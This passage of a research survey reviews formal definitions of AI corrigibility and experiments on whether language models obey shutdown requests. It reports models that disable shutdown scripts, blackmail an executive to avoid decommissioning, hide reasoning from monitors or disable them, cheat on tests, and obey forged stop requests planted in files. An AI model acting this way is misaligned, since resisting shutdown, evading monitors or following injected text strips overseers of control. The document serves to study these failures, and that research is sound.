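Designers can try to remove an incentive directly. Under one early proposal, utility indifference, the agent receives extra utility on shutdown to offset whatever it loses. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that such an agent still has no reason to keep the off-switch working, and may build successors that can't be shut down.

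### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility in terms of what the agent does and what follows from it. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if anyone requests shutdown, the agent and everything it has created shut down, with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them, on average, than stopping.
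- Caution: E[*U* if the agent is shut down] ≥ 0, where *U* is the person's utility and 0 is a neutral level.

They prove that the person's expected utility under such an agent is never below 0. Whatever the person observes, if continuing is at least as good as stopping, they lose nothing by letting the agent go on. If continuing is worse, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The person therefore always does at least as well as with shutdown, and caution guarantees that shutdown is worth at least 0.

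In the four rooms, blocking the doorway is again worth +1 if the person doesn't need rooms 3 and 4 and −3 if they do, and the two cases are equally likely. Stopping while still holding the crate is worth 0. Each robot below intends to block the doorway.

| What the robot does | Obedient | Person vigilant | Cautious | Average for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces its plan and stops on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
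| Announces its plan and ignores the button | No | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Claims to be going to the corner, but would stop on request | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |
| Balances the crate so that stopping drops it in the doorway, but would stop on request | Yes | Yes | No | −1 |

In the bottom two rows, the log contains no disobedience because the person never presses the button. They either don't know the plan or can't improve the outcome.

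Even obedience can't be verified from a log of past requests alone, because the condition also covers requests that nobody made. Testers can press the button at random moments. If the robot stops every time in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in situations like the ones tested. They also need to define what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt mention systems that have handed their work to other agents, and systems running an electricity network, where cutting the power could be dangerous.

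Vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's own utility. To check vigilance, a tester would have to know at each moment what the person had been told, what the agent was about to do, and how much the person would mind. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this difficulty. Anyone who had the person's true utility function could tell the agent to maximise it, and corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying that function.

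Experimenters can get around this by paying volunteers according to the outcome, since they then know when a volunteer should have pressed the button. The result would apply only to those volunteers and that agent, because, as Carey and Everitt stress, shutdown instructability depends on both the agent and the particular person using it. An agent that keeps an attentive tester vigilant may not do the same for a tired user.

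Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate their definition in practice. To help people stay vigilant, developers could train agents to explain the consequences of their plans, or have AI advisers debate them. For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest the side-effect penalties of Turner and colleagues and of Krakovna and colleagues, which don't require the person's exact values but do require a baseline and a choice of outcomes. They also argue that their definition is easier to test than one based on the agent's intentions. This is true of obedience, but testing vigilance requires finding out what the person knows and wants.

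Good outcomes don't establish obedience either. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the opposite of the right instruction, then does the opposite of what it was told, so it shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the same behaviour would leave them worse off than shutdown would. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what protects people when their priorities change in this way, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

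### Five parts in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes correction part of what the agent maximises:

*U* = *α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + *α*₃*U*₃ + *α*₄*U*₄ + *α*₅*U*₅

The weights *α* decrease from first to last, and the gaps are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference, truthfulness or low impact. The right-hand column lists Nayebi's suggestions for estimating each part in a language model.

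| Part | Value | Suggested estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | Log-probability of a stop token |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the probability that the off-switch works | Causal influence of the action on the switch |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | Factual accuracy, checked against retrieved text |
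| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary rewards | Distance between internal representations |
| Task | The value of the outcome, between −*B* and *B* | A reward model trained on ratings |

In the four rooms, *B* is 3, and weights of 60, 40, 30, 20 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval scores 120 points more than acting without it. The truthfulness, impact and task parts can together favour acting by at most 86 points (60 + 20 + 6), so the robot always waits. It waits even if the person often makes mistakes and the robot is nearly certain that they won't mind. Under those conditions, the robot in the off-switch game would act without asking.

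Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact low, and only then pursues the task. This doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, so an overseer who approves everything ends up with −2 instead of −1. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do, and neither condition can be confirmed from a log.

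The impact part also seems to create an odd incentive, because it counts the effects of actions the person has approved. If the auxiliary rewards record which rooms the person can reach, blocking the doorway changes two of the four rewards and subtracts 10 points (20 × 0.5) from the robot's score, while the task adds at most 1. The robot would therefore score higher by choosing true statements that lead the person to refuse. Truthfulness as defined here doesn't prevent this, since it only requires that each message be true.

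Some parts are much easier to estimate than others. A log shows whether an agent waited for approval. The probability of a stop token is weaker evidence, because it measures only how likely the model is to end its text. Testers could check switch access by copying a software system after an action and pressing the switch in the copy. Measuring truthfulness requires someone who can check each statement. Nayebi points to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but a model could do well on it and still misreport which files it had deleted. The last two parts require deciding which outcomes count as impact and finding out what people value, problems that earlier sections discuss.

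### Is the rest ordinary machine learning?

Nayebi concludes that what remains is "the standard machine-learning problem" of learning the five parts accurately. The abstract describes the guarantee in terms of mean-squared error, which developers can estimate from test data. But the theorem for a single decision assumes a limit on the worst error over all possible histories:

*P*(failure) ≤ *C* × (*ε*₁ + 4*ε*₂)

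Failure means the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. *ε*₁ is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and *ε*₂ is the largest error in the learned utility. *C* is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger, and is about 0.31 with the weights above. Even if the agent plans perfectly, *ε*₂ must be below 0.008 points, on a scale from −153 to 93, to keep the bound on failure below 1%.

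A low average test error doesn't guarantee that the worst error is small, and the bound on the failure probability depends on the worst error. Suppose the learned utility is exactly right in all but one of a million equally likely histories, and wrong by 200 points in that one. The mean-squared error is only 0.04, but the worst error is 200, which puts the bound far above 1, where it rules nothing out. An agent that plans also seeks out histories with high learned utility instead of visiting histories at random. If the error makes disabling the off-switch look like the best option available, the agent will look for a way to do it.

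The theorem could be made easier to apply by replacing the worst error with the average error in the histories that two policies produce: the agent's own policy, and the same policy with each failure corrected. The proof uses the worst error only to limit this average. Testers could in principle measure the average by running both policies, if they could score the true utility in each history.

The other assumption also needs to change, because it is circular. *ε*₁ measures the agent's shortfall in the true utility, so a small *ε*₁ already implies that failures are rare, whatever the learned utility is. Measuring the shortfall in the learned utility instead avoids this problem and gives a bound of the same form.

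The theorem for many decisions is even harder to apply. It requires the benefit of one correct move to outweigh anything that could happen afterwards, which limits how much the agent can value future rewards. With the weights in the required order, the conditions can hold only if the discount factor *γ* is below 1/9, so a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. (The low-impact margin is at most *α*₄, but it must exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, and that sum is more than 4*α*₄.) Nayebi gives a looser limit and suggests clipping rewards for agents that look further ahead. But clipping also shrinks the benefit of a correct move, and can't raise the limit above 1/2.

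The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of decisions. For ten decisions and a *γ* of 0.1, it contains a factor of about 1.1 billion. The guarantee of net benefit holds only if the task utility in every safe history averages at least *B*, its maximum, and even then only if there is no error. Nayebi's single-step theorem is useful for explaining how to rank priorities, but the multi-step version gives almost no assurance about an agent that plans ahead.

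### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Elliott Thornley's proposal starts from how long the agent runs before shutdown, which is easy to observe. An agent that always prefers longer runs has a reason to resist shutdown, so Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect four coins in five steps than two in five steps, but has no preference between a run of two steps and a run of five. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

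Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, score agents on two quantities:

Neutrality = −Σ *P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ *P*(*l*) × (average coins collected in runs of length *l* / most that any policy could average in runs of length *l*)

*P*(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*, and neutrality is the entropy of this distribution. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 bit if they are equally likely, 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 bits if they are 99% and 1%.

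Suppose the four-room robot shuts down after one step unless it presses a button that gives it three steps. In one step, it can only drop the crate in the doorway. A crate in the doorway is worth 1, and a crate in the corner is worth 4. With three steps, each robot in the table puts the crate in the corner.

| How often the robot delays shutdown | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
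| Never | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 | 2.5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 1 | 3.7 |
| Always | 0 bits | 1 | 4 |

Usefulness is 1 in every row because the definition compares a robot only with others that have the same amount of time.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces DReST, a reward function designed to train agents for both scores. The agent repeats the same task many times, and its reward for a given length shrinks each time it chooses that length again. If the discount is 0.8 and the agent has chosen the long run five more times than the short one, it now gets about a third as much reward for the long run as for the short one, given equally good performance. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can each time.

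Thornley and colleagues first tried this on very simple agents in small grids. Cullen and colleagues then used two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks in gridworlds with coins and a button that delays shutdown. A later blog post on the same project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds tests of two language models, which chose among four described options: a better and a worse version of a short run, and the same for a long run. All the scores below come from tasks that were not in the training data.

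| System | Training | Neutrality (bits) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, PPO | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Gridworld agent, PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before DReST | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | After DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before DReST | 0.71 | 0.94 |
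| Llama-3.1-8B | After DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gridworld agents trained with DReST were more useful than ordinary agents on new grids, but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

These scores are easy to compute because the settings are small. In the gridworlds, Cullen and colleagues calculated them exactly from the policy and the environment's transition probabilities, which they say would be impractical in larger environments. With the language models, the experimenters read the probability of each option directly. For an agent on an open-ended task, testers would have to repeat the task and count how often each length occurs. Small samples make agents look less neutral than they are, so an agent with even odds would average about 0.92 bits over ten runs. Testers would also have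 to score each task separately, because an agent that always extends one task and never extends another isn't neutral on either, even though its lengths look random when pooled. To score usefulness, they would also need to know the best achievable result at each length, which is rarely known outside a game.

### Does neutrality stop an agent from resisting shutdown?

A 2025 proof by Thornley provides the argument for choosing lengths at random, which isn't in itself what people want from a corrigible system. According to the proof, an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and meets some other conditions, will never give up anything it values to change its chances of a longer run. Suppose an agent faces even odds of a short run worth 10 points and a long run worth 30, for an average of 20. By giving up 2 points whichever run it gets, it could raise the chance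 of the long run to 90% and average 26. An agent that maximises its average score would make that trade. A neutral agent would refuse because it compares only runs of the same length, and 8 is worse than 10 and 28 is worse than 30.

*Towards shutdownable agents* describes a test with 500 prompts of this kind, which differ from anything in the training data. Before DReST training, Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training cut these to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. The trained models would therefore almost never pay if they always gave their most likely answer, but would still pay about a quarter of the time if they sampled their answers. At Llama's rate, a model that samples its answers would have a 93% chance of paying at least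 once in ten independent decisions.

On further prompts, Qwen mostly behaved as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when influence did not change the score at any length. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when influence would have improved its score at every length. It may have learned a simpler rule, such as avoiding options that mention shutdown. Cullen and colleagues had earlier tested a smaller Llama model with prompts in which it could influence a human overseer, and DReST reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

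Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents lose too much performance. Longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and a neutral agent ignores this. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. In the crate example, the neutral robot averages 2.5 when it could have had 4. If the corner were worth 100, it would average 50.5, and the loss has no upper limit as the corner's value rises. However, a robot that is equally likely to choose either of two lengths never loses more than half of what it could have had.

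I found no published reply to Thorstad, but Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

Thornley argues that when chance events decide how long a run lasts, a neutral agent works as well as one that is certain it can't affect its own shutdown. That would be enough for most jobs, since few require an agent to postpone its own shutdown. Nobody on the project has tested this yet.

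The proposal also doesn't rule out an agent creating successors. A reply beneath *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that a neutral agent would create subagents if this looked worthwhile at every trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to keep other kinds of subagents secret.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

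*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines a goal as corrigible when the agent's best actions would stay the same if that goal were guaranteed to survive any update that people send through an approved channel. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking updates. The definition compares the best actions in two worlds, one of them hypothetical, so no recording of an agent's behaviour can confirm that its goal is corrigible.

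Hudson's main contribution is a recipe for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. Designers first give the agent a free option to refuse updates. They then reward each action immediately, with the total that the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused all updates. Finally, they add a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting:

New reward = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refusing updates) + *δ* if the agent accepts updates

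Suppose the robot earns 1 for putting the crate down and loses 0.1 per step, and the person presses the stop button half the time, in which case the robot earns nothing. Disabling the button takes one extra step. With a *δ* of 0.01, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Use the doorway, ignore the button | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Use the doorway, obey the button | 0.45 | 0.91 |
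| Disable the button, then use the doorway | 0.80 | 0.80, or 0.81 if it accepts updates |

Under the original goal, the robot ignores the button if it can and disables it otherwise. Under the transformed goal, it does best by going straight to the doorway and stopping if asked. It still blocks the doorway when nobody objects, because the transformation makes the original goal's faults correctable but doesn't remove them.

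Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first update request, provided that the original goal does not include its own survival and that an action's effects do not depend on the agent's goal. The agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so has no disadvantage for it, so designers have to make sure that every way of blocking them has one. To discourage the agent from creating incorrigible successors, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create them and penalises those actions. Hudson leaves open how to write that list for a real system, which is the hard part.

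Ordinary runs provide data on what the imaginary refusal would be worth, because accepting and refusing lead to the same results when nobody sends an update. In a gridworld with one approved shutdown signal and one unapproved one, agents trained this way usually disabled only the unapproved signal, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second gridworld, where updates changed which fruit the agent should pick, giving agents a large reward for updates worked about as well as this training.

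Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without training them. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat.

| Version of the prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to hide their reasoning |
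|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, told the monitor can be disabled | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost stopped evading the monitor, which is what the transformation is meant to achieve. But they were following a goal described in the prompt, so this doesn't show that training would give them that goal. Hudson also didn't compare the transformed goal with a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, so a simpler prompt might have worked just as well.

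### How much of each definition is behaviour?

| Definition | Recorded behaviour | What would have happened otherwise | What people value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Whether the agent stopped when asked | Whether it would have stopped at other moments | Vigilance and caution |
| Five-part utility | Whether it waited for approval, and what it told people | Whether the switch would still have worked, and the impact compared with doing nothing | The task part, and the choice of auxiliary rewards |
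| Neutrality and usefulness | How long each run lasted | How often it would choose each length on the same task, and the best possible result at each length | Only the score that the experimenters assign |
| Corrigible goal | Whether it accepted updates or blocked them | Its best actions if its goal were sure to survive | Nothing beyond the original goal |

Neutrality depends least on anyone's values, but it is also the furthest from what Soares and colleagues asked for. In the gridworlds, shutdown happens when time runs out, so an agent can score a full bit without ever receiving a request to stop. Obedience tests include the request, and testers can run them on any system that has an off-switch. These tests don't check whether the person knew enough to make the request, and shutdown instructability protects people only if they know enough to make it.

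## What do shutdown tests on current models establish?

Several groups have tested whether language models obey requests to shut down. Some models sabotaged their shutdown in nine runs out of ten, while others never refused a stop request in about 3,000 attempts. Much of the difference comes from how the testers worded the request and what they counted as a refusal.

### A maths task with a shutdown script

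In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. As Thorstad describes it, each model worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by editing or disabling the script.

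OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about it. Asking the model in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

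*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of who may halt AI systems and how, adds that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's message. It also reports resistance rates of up to 97% despite an explicit instruction. The 97% presumably comes from tests with the instruction in the system prompt, since it is well above the 72% that Grok 4 reached with the instruction in the user's message.

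Thorstad objects that this is a single task in which resisting did no harm, and that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that remained after models were instructed to allow shutdown. The form of compliance was also odd, because nobody told the model to stop working. To comply, it had to ask for the next problem after being told that doing so would shut it down.

### Resistance or confusion?

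Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while reasoning. They ran each prompt version below 1,000 times.

| What the model knew | Asked for the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown outranks all other instructions, and complying means continuing to ask for problems | 100% |
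| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

With the clarified prompts, o3 and o4-mini also never resisted shutdown in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models had resisted because they were trying to finish their assigned task, and that their behavior in this environment is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

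Their scoring was stricter than the original. A model failed if it saved its work and then accepted shutdown, or if it did nothing at all. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated that as the way to accept a shutdown. The clarified prompt corrected this error and also stated the priority, so the rise from 84% to 100% doesn't show how much each change contributed. A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, used the original, looser scoring. In it, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original prompts and in none of 100 with the clarified ones.

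When a request is ambiguous, the failure rate mixes two quantities. Let *m* be the share of runs in which the model concludes that the user would rather have the task finished, and *r* the share of the other runs in which it resists a request it has understood. If every misreading leads to resistance, then

Observed rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

A 16% resistance rate could mean that the model misreads 16% of shutdown requests and would never knowingly resist, or that it understands every request and resists 16% of them. More runs with the same prompt wouldn't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a broader version of this problem, in which behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they choose.

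Clearer wording should reduce *m*, but it may also suppress *r*. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their task and acted on it, which is the reasoning that worries safety researchers, and that a firm instruction only outweighed it. A member of the team replied that a goal from the prompt, which a better prompt can override, is much less dangerous than a goal the model has in every conversation. Another commenter thought the original warning was clear enough, because someone told to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz wouldn't hide it. The team compared the situation to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end might be part of the puzzle. In 89% of the failures that followed a warning, Gemini had raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

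An agent that keeps running after a stop request has not obeyed it, even if the cause was a misunderstanding. The cause does matter for claims about incentives, which this experiment can't settle.

### Stop requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary tasks into shutdown tests. Its program cuts short a recording of an agent at work and inserts a stop request. The model under test receives the recording as its own history and can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature. A model that suspects a trick can use the check to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator.

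The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in open-source software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding assistant). The design called for 63,000 responses, using 50 recordings from each source, six wordings of the request, ten positions and seven models. Overall, the models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2 (3.6% of responses), followed by SWE-chat (1.4%) and SWE-bench Verified (0.8%).

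| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is an average over request wordings and positions that the experimenters chose. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop but only 1.0% of notices that the task had been cancelled. On Terminal-Bench, its noncompliance rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end, mostly because it treated the request as suspicious less often. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1% over the same range. A different mix of wordings and positions would have produced different averages and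 perhaps a different ranking.

In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without comment. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would miss these failures. When the output included a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry.

Some models kept working even after a successful signature check. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after one, but models verified about 74% of all requests there, so most failures could be expected to follow a check. The published shares imply a failure rate of about 1.1% after a successful check and 2.0% otherwise. Biyani and colleagues point out that the models chose when to check, so the difference doesn't show that checking makes them comply.

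Some of these failures are probably mistakes with the response format. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures with usable labels, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. The share was 46% among failures on the plain request to stop, nearly all of which were Qwen's.

### Replies that are neither a stop nor a refusal

The table leaves out empty or garbled replies, which neither stopped nor continued the task. Biyani and colleagues didn't count these as failures. On Terminal-Bench they made up 20.0% of DeepSeek's responses, 14.4% of Qwen's and 6.1% of Fable 5's. If anything other than a clear stop counts as a failure, the failure rates are 28.5% for DeepSeek, 26.1% for Qwen and 6.1% for Fable 5. DeepSeek then does worse than Qwen, and Fable 5 no longer has a perfect score.

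This affects one of the paper's main comparisons. The researchers also ran both benchmarks without the signature check, using 300 responses per model on each. They report that Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0%, but only the second figure includes replies that were neither a stop nor a refusal. With those replies included in both, the rate rose from 6.1% to 23.0%. Kimi's rate rose from 5.9% to 29.1% and Qwen's from 26.1% to 47.5%, while DeepSeek's fell from 28.5% to 6.7%, perhaps because DeepSeek had trouble with the longer protocol's format. The check still seems to help most models on this benchmark, though by less than the paper reports.

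### Stopping when the wrong person asks

An agent that stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop would pass all of these tests, but anyone able to add text to its input could shut it down. *The Law of Stop* describes such a case, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

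Biyani and colleagues tested for this error in runs without the signature check by planting a stop request in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The planted text announced an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. It had the same wording as the genuine requests, so we can directly compare how agents responded to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases with the planted request.

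| Model | Stopped for the genuine request (50 trials) | Stopped for the planted copy (32 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check the source, agents trade one failure for the other. The tradeoff looks milder when the wording is held constant. Fable 5, Kimi and DeepSeek distinguished the two kinds of request fairly well, though the samples are small and this wording produced the fewest refusals of the six wordings. The distinction was not easy, because the genuine requests also arrived attached to command output.

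A compliance rate describes only the middle column. To see why both columns matter, suppose that one four-room robot responds to stop messages as Gemini did and another as Fable 5 did. Ignoring a genuine message costs 3, because the robot goes on to block a doorway that the person needs. Stopping for a forgery costs 0.7, the value of getting the crate to the corner. If a share *f* of messages are forged, the average losses per message are

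Gemini-like robot: *f* × 0.81 × 0.7

Fable-like robot: (1 − *f*) × 0.04 × 3 + *f* × 0.03 × 0.7

The Gemini-like robot is better when fewer than about 18% of messages are forgeries, and the Fable-like robot is better when more are. Someone choosing between them would need to know both error rates, how much harm each kind of error does, and roughly how often people forge requests. The formal definitions of corrigibility don't include this information. If a definition requires the agent to stop when *anyone* asks, then all 26 of Gemini's false stops would be correct under a literal reading.

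A signature check should help with both errors, but this experiment doesn't show that it reduces false stops. The planted requests appeared only in runs without the check, and every completed check on the two benchmarks confirmed that the request was genuine.

### How much do 3,000 responses without a refusal prove?

On SWE-chat, four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5) had no recorded failures in 2,994 responses each. That doesn't mean their true failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

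*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

What shutdown tests establish depends on what counts as an independent trial. Each session supplied about 60 responses to the same work. If a model's behaviour depends entirely on the session, those 60 responses provide no more evidence than one would.

| Independent unit | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 2,994 | 0.1% |
| Session | 50 | 5.8% |
| Software repository | 42 | 6.9% |
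| Wording of the request | 6 | 39% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for predicting how the model would respond to a new wording. It assumes the six wordings were a random sample, which they weren't, but it shows how little six examples can establish.

For a new session with the same wordings, the upper bound on the failure rate of a model that never failed is probably between 0.1% and 5.8%. Other models' failures help narrow that range. Biyani and colleagues calculated their error margins by resampling whole sessions, so the margins are wider if failures cluster within sessions. On SWE-chat, the margins for Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are about as wide as 1,600 to 2,000 independent responses would give. If any failures by the other four models would cluster to the same extent, the upper bound for those models is just under 0.2%. But DeepSeek's failures on SWE-bench clustered so strongly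 that its 3,000 responses were equivalent to only about 240 independent ones, and a model with no failures in 240 independent trials could still have a failure rate of 1.2%. We can't tell which case applies to a model that never failed, because it has no failures to check for clustering.

All of these bounds also assume that the sessions resemble the work the model will do. The researchers chose sessions that their software could replay, each with a single task from the user. They counted only outright failures, which excludes the 2.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's SWE-chat responses that were neither a stop nor a refusal.

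### Did the tests look like tests?

A model might stop on request only because it suspects it is being evaluated. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score for SWE-chat transcripts rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when they included the stop request and the reply. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored above 0.9 with or without them.

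The 0.79 is less of a problem than it seems, because the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use. By this measure, the SWE-chat tests are about as convincing as ordinary conversations. But the rise from 0.43 suggests that the stop request, or the exchange it started, was itself a clue that the conversation was a test. The scores also reflect how the transcripts looked to outside judges and don't directly measure what the tested models suspected.

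### Obedience, and little else

ShutdownMod tests whether an agent stops when asked. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. Their tests give the agent no off-switch to tamper with and don't check whether agents it has created also stop. They also don't measure vigilance or caution, the conditions that make obedience protect people.

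The maths task goes slightly further, because the model can reach the shutdown script and has a reason to disable it. But in both studies, the model's only reason to keep running was a task in the prompt or the recording. A model that had acquired its own goal in training might behave differently, and Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models deliberately trained to have such goals.

Even as measures of obedience, the tests cover only the model's reply. *The Law of Stop* stresses that a model's output takes effect only through the program that runs the model, which an operator can halt by closing an account or cutting a connection. A model that refuses to stop may therefore still be easy to stop. Agreeing to stop doesn't necessarily end anything either, since ShutdownMod records the model's decision without shutting down a live process.

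In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on construct validity, content validity (whether a study covered all of the property in question) and external validity (whether its results would generalise to real use). For self-preservation, which they define as resisting shutdown, they found two suitable studies and advised caution about both on all three criteria. Both studies used artificial crises, and in one the model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully. They call the evidence "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the risk.

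Their search ended in August 2025, so they rated neither the maths task nor ShutdownMod, but their questions are easy to apply to both. The maths task has weak construct validity as a measure of self-preservation, because confusion about instructions can produce the same result. ShutdownMod has stronger construct validity as a measure of obedience, because its requests are explicit and its authors checked how recognisable the tests were. Its main construct problem is the handful of models' replies that expressed agreement to stop but used the wrong format. It has poor content validity for corrigibility as a whole. Its external validity is better than that of a staged crisis, though it covers only software work.

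Results can depend heavily on how realistic the test is. *The Law of Stop* compares two studies. In the first, which used staged dilemmas, leading models blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs to avoid being decommissioned. In the second, a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. The studies measured different behaviour, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of realism. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies and found that none had high external validity. They suspect that this may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would give a model a real opportunity to escape control.

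## Does a measure stay valid when systems are trained on it or recognise the test?

A measure can be accurate when researchers first check it and misleading later. This can happen if developers train a system to score well on the measure, if the system meets situations nobody tested, or if the system recognises the test and behaves differently.

### When is it safe to train on a proxy?

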